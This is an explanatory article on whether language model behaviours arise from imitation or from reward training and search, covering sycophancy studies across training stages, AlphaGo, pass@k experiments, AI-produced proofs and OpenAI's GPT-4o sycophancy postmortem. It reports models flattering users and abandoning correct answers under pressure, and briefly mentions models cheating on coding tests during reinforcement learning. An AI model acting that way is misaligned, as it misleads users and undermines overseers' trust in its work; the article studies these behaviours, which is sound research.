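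The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models davinci and code-davinci-002 agreed with the user 49% and 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rate was 93% for text-davinci-003, which had been through reinforcement learning, and 95% for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers without reinforcement learning.

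The two companies' base models may really have behaved differently, though the scoring methods also differed. Perez and colleagues counted how often the agreeing answer was the more likely of the two, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. If a model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, the first method yields 100 percent and the second 60 percent. But nostalgebraist later tried both methods and found little difference.

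Researchers then turned to human preferences. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined answers that people had compared for RLHF. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) summarises their finding that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Selecting answers with a model of those preferences could also increase several forms of sycophancy. These results made preference training the usual suspected cause, although the study did not establish when such training makes a model more sycophantic.

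### When optimising a reward amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for this. They consider a user who holds a false belief and a model that either agrees or corrects the user. Training maximises a learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result has a known form:

New probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

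Here β is the strength of the optimisation. If p is the starting model's rate of agreement, the change in that rate is

Change = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement rises exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀.

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54 percent, and with β = 3 it rises to 90 percent. A model that imitated the starting model would still agree 30 percent of the time.

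The factor p × (1 − p) offers some protection, because a model that almost never agrees has few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. With β = 1, a starting rate of 1 percent rises to only 2.7 percent. Stronger optimisation weakens this protection, and with β = 3 the same model reaches 17 percent. A starting rate of exactly zero stays at zero, because this kind of training reweights answers the model could already give.

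When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. Strong optimisation is also sensitive to rare, highly rewarded answers. Suppose every correction earns 0, nine in ten agreeing answers earn −1, and the tenth earns 5 because it is charming. Agreeing answers then average −0.4, so weak optimisation (β = 0.1) reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation (β = 1) makes the charming answers so much more likely that agreement rises.

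Shapira and colleagues also asked what bias in people's comparisons makes the reward learned from them favour agreement. Under the usual model of preferences, the answer depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, which can differ from a simple majority. If raters choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54 percent of the time overall. But the average log-odds is slightly negative, at −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

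Some evidence suggests that people have the bias this requires. In the *Science* study, participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model rated its replies higher in quality and trusted it more, even though the conversations made them less willing to repair the conflict.

Shapira and colleagues tested their condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On these questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies raised the rate of agreement, and picking from more replies raised it further. On the other questions, the same procedure lowered the rate of agreement.

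Under the theorem, whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on the reward, the starting model and the mix of questions. The proof also assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and real training has neither.

### A rise at preference training without flattery in the data

Preference training can also increase sycophancy when no person has compared the answers, as in Olmo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They objected to each answer in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. The model abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and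 32 percent of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning barely changed the rate.

The preference data contain almost nothing that resembles this behaviour. Only 4 percent of the examples are conversations with more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of about 260,000 examples. The preferred answers also do not agree with users more in general. A judge model found agreement in 5.9 percent of preferred answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. The labeller bias that Shapira and colleagues describe therefore cannot be the direct cause here.

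Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. When challenged, the larger model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A student trained only on these pairs gave up correct answers at a rate of 35 percent. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6 percent. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

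Both the training text and the training objective mattered. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate only the preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

A simplified calculation shows how training on the contrast between two teachers' answers can have a larger effect than imitation. A student that imitates the preferred answers can at most become a copy of the teacher that wrote them. Under ideal conditions and at one setting of its strength, DPO multiplies the student's starting probability for each answer by the ratio of the preferred teacher's probability to the other teacher's. If the preferred teacher caves to a challenge 22.5 percent of the time, the other teacher 1 percent, and the student 12 percent at the start, the student ends at about 80 percent, far above either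 teacher. The real student moved much less, partly because the preference data contained no such challenges.

Blank and colleagues could not find a small set of examples responsible for the rise. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs, chosen by comparing activations, did not reduce it. In this respect the result resembles the case where a student model picked up its teacher's liking for owls from lists of numbers, but the explanation for that case depended largely on teacher and student starting from the same model. Here the teachers were Qwen models and the student was Olmo. The answers were also ordinary text, so they may carry traces of the larger model's style that a judge looking for agreement would miss. It is still unexplained how a difference between teachers on ordinary prompts makes the student more likely to give way when challenged.

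### How firmly a model held its answer

A model may rarely change its answer because the user's input has little effect on it, or because the input has an effect but the model's confidence in its answer is very high. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations in 13 checkpoints from five model families, covering base models and their post-trained versions.

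The experiment first measured a model's lead, which is how far the log-probability of its own answer exceeds that of the wrong answer the user will suggest. It then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how much the lead shrank, a loss called the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 3 therefore changes the answer of a model with a lead of 2, but not of a model with a lead of 8.

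Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead by between 2 and 20. They followed suggestions in the prompt less often than their base models did, though the suggestions influenced them no less. Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than to others, for instance to a professor over a stranger known to be usually wrong. Base and finished models ranked the speakers in the same order in 196 of 200 cases, which came from repeating ten such comparisons across model families and four sets of questions.

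One would expect a model that imitates human writing to give weight to a knowledgeable source, because in that writing the answer a professor names is more likely to be right. But part of the effect doesn't depend on endorsement, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. The three base models that could be scored mostly kept their correct answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. The released models gave up the answers they held least firmly more than half the time. If the user named an alternative in this second message, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly,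 compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. Some switched almost as readily from firmly held answers as from loosely held ones, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than reconsidering the evidence.

This new behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model showed it most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each stage.

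De Marez and colleagues found the same effect of firmness in a larger study of 56 open models, which tested claims placed in the prompt. On identical items, instruction tuning reduced how often models abandoned the truth from 23.3 to 16.3 percent, mainly by increasing their initial preference for it. Relative to that preference, the tuned models were no more resistant to pressure than the base models. The benefit also depended on size, and several instruction-tuned models with 4 billion parameters or fewer were less robust than their base versions.

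### The case against blaming preferences

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three established sycophancy tests to each training stage of three models with public training recipes. In the first test, a simulated user disputes correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the most elaborate of which include invented citations. The second is the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, in which a score of 50 percent is neutral. The third measures social sycophancy.

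| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
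| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the supervised models scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

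Most of the rise in social sycophancy clearly happens between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, while the model is still learning by imitation. For opinions, the 92 percent figure understates the importance of preference training because it includes sycophancy already present in the base model in supervised fine-tuning's share. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in Olmo 3's opinion score, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

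Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates answers agreeing with a user from answers that disagree, and measured how strongly training examples activate it. On average, preference examples scored about the same as supervised examples in SmolLM3, somewhat higher in Olmo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. Because supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, the researchers conclude that it exposes models to more sycophancy in total.

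This part of the argument is weaker. The amount of exposure is a poor measure of effect when the objectives differ, since preference training learns from the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, and averaging the two hides that difference. The direction may pick up cheerfulness as well as agreement. The highest-scoring data sets contained many named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased".

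### Whether the studies conflict

The sharpest apparent conflict concerns Olmo 3 7B. Blank and colleagues found that caving rose from 12 to 32 percent at DPO, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on rebuttals. Both tests count correct answers that a model abandons. However, Blank and colleagues sent one brief objection and required a short answer, while Yang and colleagues used longer rebuttals with arguments and citations, which already made the supervised model cave 60.5 percent of the time. A test with such strong pressure could easily miss a change in how a model responds to mild objections. The results are compatible, but only the test with brief objections supports the claim that Olmo 3's caving arose mainly at DPO.

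Three independent studies, led by Blank, Yao and Yang, found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced the model's tendency to abandon correct answers. The preference data seems to be the reason. When Blank and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones from the large Qwen model and the rejected answers with ones from the small one, this tendency more than doubled, as it had in Olmo 3. This experiment changed the answers but kept the model, prompts and objective the same, so it is stronger evidence about cause than any comparison of finished checkpoints. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on which answers developers pair as preferred and rejected.

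The findings on base models are harder to reconcile. Yao and colleagues' base models mostly kept their answers, but in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, the base models abandoned correct answers more often than any later version. One likely reason is that a rebuttal with a justification and a citation contains a claim as well as an objection, and Yao and colleagues found that base models do defer to claims in the prompt. Base models also produced more malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

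Reply length can also change the result. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models cannot finish their reasoning, caving to the user and correcting a real mistake behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have enough room to reason, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Yao and colleagues read only one answer letter, and Blank and colleagues asked only for a concise answer. Blank and colleagues also used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so every change counted against the model. Some of the rise they measured may therefore be a greater readiness to revise any answer, including wrong ones.

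### Chatbot text in the training data

Recent base models are doubtful evidence of what imitating human text produces, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot output and developers deliberately add more to the training data. This is a problem for stage comparisons, which rely on base models for that evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of 741 checkpoints from 30 model families, found that Olmo 3 7B started yielding to users much more just when machine-written instruction examples were added to its midtraining data. In most of the families, models yielded to users before any post-training, which then increased or decreased how much they yielded.

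Suppose a new base model is pretrained on thousands of conversations in which an older assistant flatters its users. When a prompt labels one speaker as an assistant, the model is then likely to predict flattery. Comparing the new model's training stages would correctly show that it learned this behavior in pretraining, but would not show where the behavior first came from, which may have been the older assistant's preference training.

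Chatbot text in the training data might help explain why OpenAI's davinci, trained in 2020, was at chance on an opinion test while the three base models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed about 72 percent of the time. But the studies differ in their questions, scoring and models. Chatbot text cannot explain the positive result from Perez and colleagues, because they trained their models before ChatGPT's release.

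The same problem is worse for supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the supervised data was written by models that had themselves been through preference training. They could not trace this influence because the source models' recipes are secret. As a preliminary check, they scored human answers from Reddit, the Stanford Human Preferences data, and found less activation of the sycophancy direction than in the supervised or preference data of any of the three models. If that difference reflects agreement rather than tone, an assistant can faithfully copy its fine-tuning examples and still flatter more than people do.

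## Comparing imitation alone with reward and search: new strategies

People flatter too, so the sycophancy studies mostly had to explain a difference in how often models and people do it. A strategy that no demonstrator used is harder to attribute to imitation. Lowering the sampling temperature, for example, cannot produce a move that nobody would make. Developers of the strongest systems add reinforcement learning and search, in which the system tries many options before choosing one. In the board game Go, researchers have been able to study the contribution of each separately.

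### Move 37

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built its program AlphaGo. The researchers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong players in about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted 57 percent of moves correctly. A copy of this network then played against itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. Finally, they used self-play games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

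During a match, AlphaGo simulated many continuations. At each position in a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated result of the simulations that used the move, and P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move. The search has tried this move n times and all moves from the position N times in total, and c is a constant.

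The formula lets the search eventually try a move that people would hardly ever play. Suppose c = 5, an ordinary move has P = 0.4 and Q = 0.1, and an odd move has P = 0.0001 and Q = 0 until the search tries it. After 100 simulations, 60 of them on the ordinary move, the ordinary move scores 0.43 and the odd move scores 0.005. After 100,000 simulations, 60,000 of them on the ordinary move, the scores are 0.11 and 0.16, so the search tries the odd move. If the results are good, its Q rises and the search returns to it.

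In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and astonished professional commentators with move 37 of the second game. Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016) that AlphaGo had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose 200 of the legal moves in a position each have that probability. Together they have a probability of 2 percent, so if the network is calibrated, people play one of them about once in every 50 such positions. Most of these moves are mistakes. A perfect imitator would also play move 37 occasionally, but no more often than any of the 199 others. The judgement that this particular move was good came from the search and the value network, not from imitation. People can also find good moves with such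 low probabilities. According to Metz, AlphaGo gave the same odds to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game Lee won.

Silver and colleagues found, however, that the search worked better with the imitation network's move probabilities than with those of the stronger copy trained by self-play. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

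### Go without human games

In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained the next version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. Its network started from random play, with only the rules. The network guided a search that chose the moves, then learned to predict both those moves and the winner.

The network learned to predict the moves by minimising cross-entropy, as language models do in pretraining. But the moves came from its own search, which generally played better than the network alone. Each improvement in the network also improved the search, which then produced better moves for the network to imitate. An imitation loss can therefore be part of a process that goes far beyond human play, provided that something else keeps producing better examples.

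For the most direct comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within 24 hours of training. Both players used the same search method during games, so that search cannot explain the difference. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer some variants that they had not known.

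Search remained important after training. A larger version that trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Under the usual rating formula, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

People have since learned from such programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that their play became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared. A network trained on recent human games might therefore give higher probabilities to moves that would have seemed very strange in 2015.

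Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, so a program can learn to play it without human examples. Language models, however, start with a huge number of human solutions, and reward might only teach them to use those solutions more reliably.

### Counting attempts

To test that possibility, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

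pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | pass@256 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 1% |

A large k therefore reveals abilities that a model rarely shows, but it cannot distinguish an ability the model lacks from one that appears once in a million attempts. One would need about 693,000 samples for a 50% chance of seeing such a rare ability.

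A model with a lower average score on a set of problems can overtake another as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a reward-trained model has a 90 percent chance on six problems in ten and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the base model scores 5 percent and the trained model 54 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model scores almost 100 percent and the trained model 60 percent.

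Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison on programming problems, the starting model solved about 24 percent with one attempt and the trained model about 28 percent. With 128 attempts, the starting model solved about half and the trained model about 43 percent. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

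As training continued, first-attempt success on the training problems kept improving, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made models better at finding solutions already within the base model's reach, but worse at finding some less common ones. Imitating a stronger model did extend what the student could solve, because a new demonstrator brings in solutions from outside and a reward does not. This may be surprising, since imitation is usually seen as the conservative stage.

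They also computed how predictable the trained models' solutions were to the base models, and found them well within the range of the base models' own output. This supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the predictability of each token doesn't give the chance of a correct answer. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁶, but the model may still solve the problem in one attempt out of ten if there are enough acceptable wordings.

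*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changed how answers were drawn from a base model, without using reward. It used repeated resampling to approximate favouring whole answers to which the base model gave high probability, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems rose from about 50 to about 75 percent, compared with about 79 percent after reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from reward can thus come from the base model's own probabilities, though this sampling method takes more computation per answer.

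### Lucky guesses and longer training

Pass@k may credit a model for reaching the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. Under this stricter count, the reward-trained model kept its lead over the base model on AIME problems at large k.

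Yue and colleagues checked samples of reasoning by hand and found that most of the rare successes they examined included at least one sound solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because it is hard to guess a program that passes a full set of tests. The possibility of lucky guesses weakens the evidence from short numerical answers more than it weakens the general finding.

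Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalised drift from a reference model but periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model being trained, so it could keep changing. The trained model succeeded on some tasks, including a puzzle about moving boxes, where the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model solved a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues had found.

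The starting model in this experiment had already learned by imitating a stronger reasoning model, so the experiment does not compare reinforcement learning with imitation of human text alone. It does isolate what the additional reinforcement learning changed.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built families of programming problems on which the starting model failed in all 128 attempts. With no successes, a reward for fully correct programs gives no useful signal, so they first rewarded partial success, such as passing some of the tests, and later required a complete solution. The success rate on some families stayed near zero for a long period, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

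### How a rare solution becomes common

A base model can almost never produce a solution even when it can produce each of the parts. Suppose a proof needs six steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It then produces the whole proof once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model produces the proof in 53 percent of attempts. In a test with 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), this would look like a completely new ability, although the base model could already take every step.

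Reinforcement learning on the full proof alone would almost never produce a success to reinforce, but with easier problems or partial rewards, the model can reach the proof in stages. This also reconciles much of the evidence. Short training on problems that a model sometimes solves will mainly make its existing solutions more frequent, while training like that used by Sun and colleagues can build up to solutions the model had no realistic chance of sampling.

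In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward helps a model combine functions it has already learned. They first taught a model what each function in a set does to a string of letters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not know them from pretraining. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two functions in a row. The model learned to do this with new pairs and also improved on longer chains than any in the reward training. Imitation training on the same kind of composed problems did not produce this generalisation. The result is encouraging for reward because imitation had also done poorly on two-hop questions that combined facts from different demonstrators. However, the task is artificial, and imitation might do better with other examples.

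In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the training data for their small models, including the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were hard but not out of reach. To transfer to a new context, the models needed some exposure to it in pretraining, but a small amount was enough.

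Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. In the six-step example, the model gained the ability during pretraining if having the necessary parts is enough, but gained it from training with reward if it must solve the problem within a practical number of attempts. The second definition is more useful for predicting what a deployed model will do, since nobody will sample a million answers to see what the base model might have done. It also applies to unwanted strategies, including the cheats on coding tests that open models found during reinforcement learning without any hint.

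### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI models solved some mathematical problems for which they had no complete human solution to copy. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine describes the result as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant part of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought that no person should get credit for the solution itself.

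OpenAI released hundreds more results on October 6. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), they included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. It is NP-hard to tell whether almost all the rules can hold at once or hardly any can, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. For many optimisation problems, this makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

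Proofs in this area often write a possible answer in an error-correcting code, so that a checker can test it by reading only a few bits. The usual choice, the long code, needs 2ⁿ bits to encode one of n values, so encoding one of ten values takes 1,024 bits. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She described the construction as recursive and different from both the long code and a compact alternative, the short code.

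This is good evidence that the code was new to the field, because Moshkovitz knew the existing ones. But the proof also used noise tests, which check how an encoded answer changes when a few input bits flip at random, and these were already a standard tool. She complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied. The comments were first impressions, in messages sent on the night of the release, when people had understood almost none of the results.

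Human researchers were making progress on related problems at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone after hearing rumours of the AI proof. AI also produced a faster method for multiplying matrices, which takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson describes its approach as completely different from that of the previous record.

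### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is, in effect, that primes are spread about as evenly as if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, with an error of at most roughly √n in the count up to n. For n = 1 million, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130, which is well below √n (1,000).

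The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The estimate limits, in one direction only, how large certain weighted sums over primes can become. If the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of primes, had a zero to the right of the line where the hypothesis places its zeros, the sums would violate that limit. A known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left as well.

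Most of the ingredients mathematicians have identified in the proof so far are established. After a first look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, which links number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio likewise said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

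The most distinctive element so far is the proof's use of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The proof chains about √x of them together to control a sum of length x, so a sum up to a million takes a chain of about a thousand. Alpöge had been looking for a counterpart to an older argument from a related setting, and credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain. If that account is right, the model supplied an unexpected way to carry out Alpöge's analogy.

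Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Early descriptions of the proof fit a new connection better, but the parts people have yet to digest could still contain new mathematics. Williams considers the proof too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. But the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that an earlier result by Claude, about the distribution of primes, seemed to provide the "new real idea" that problem had needed.

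In attempts to rewrite the Riemann proof for people, the familiar part of the argument has been quicker to explain than the part most likely to hold something new. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, shortened the Lean version to about 76,000 lines, and that the shorter version passed every check. Rubinstein's 265-page guide explains how the hypothesis follows from the main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive the central arithmetic bound either. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas.

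None of these proofs shows how much imitation contributed, because the systems also had other training and could use tools, and people chose the problems and guided some of the work. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the reporting that Torres summarises. Human guidance therefore explains less of the October results, but the effects of reward training and computation still can't be separated from those of imitation.

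Lean, a proof checker, also makes rare successes more useful. One correct answer among 10,000 ordinarily helps little if nobody can tell which it is, but Lean can find it. A finished proof therefore doesn't show whether the model produced each step readily or after thousands of failures.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for the original Move 37 came from a separate AlphaGo network trained only on human play. Anthropic could try something similar by taking a base model whose training data predates the proof and giving it the argument up to the point where Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts. Sampling many continuations, with the same tools and guidance, would estimate how often imitation alone leads to that idea.

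## Observations of deployed systems

Anthropic has Claude's earlier versions and training data, which outsiders lack, so it could test how often imitation alone leads to the chain of theta lifts. When a widely used product starts behaving oddly, usually only the developer can look for the cause, so developers' own accounts are the main evidence. Some of the behaviours they describe followed a reward, some resemble human writing, and others are still unexplained.

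### Behaviour that followed a reward

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and then restored the previous version.

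In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that it trains its assistants on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

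Changes that look harmless one at a time can together reverse which answers training favours. As a toy example, suppose flattering answers earn 0.6 points less than candid ones, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.25. Candid answers still score higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three, flattering answers score 0.15 higher and training begins to favour them. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and such tests would miss this reversal.

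Tests of the combined model also failed to detect the sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, and its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the signal that may have caused the problem.

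The explanation fits the evidence that people rate sycophantic answers highly. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so the contribution of each change is unknown. In the stage-by-stage studies of open models, preference training raised sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others, which is another reason to be cautious about the explanation.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 percent. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses from Nerdy, a personality users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times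 as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

OpenAI then compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 percent of the data sets. If these mentions had no effect on the reward, the share would have been about half.

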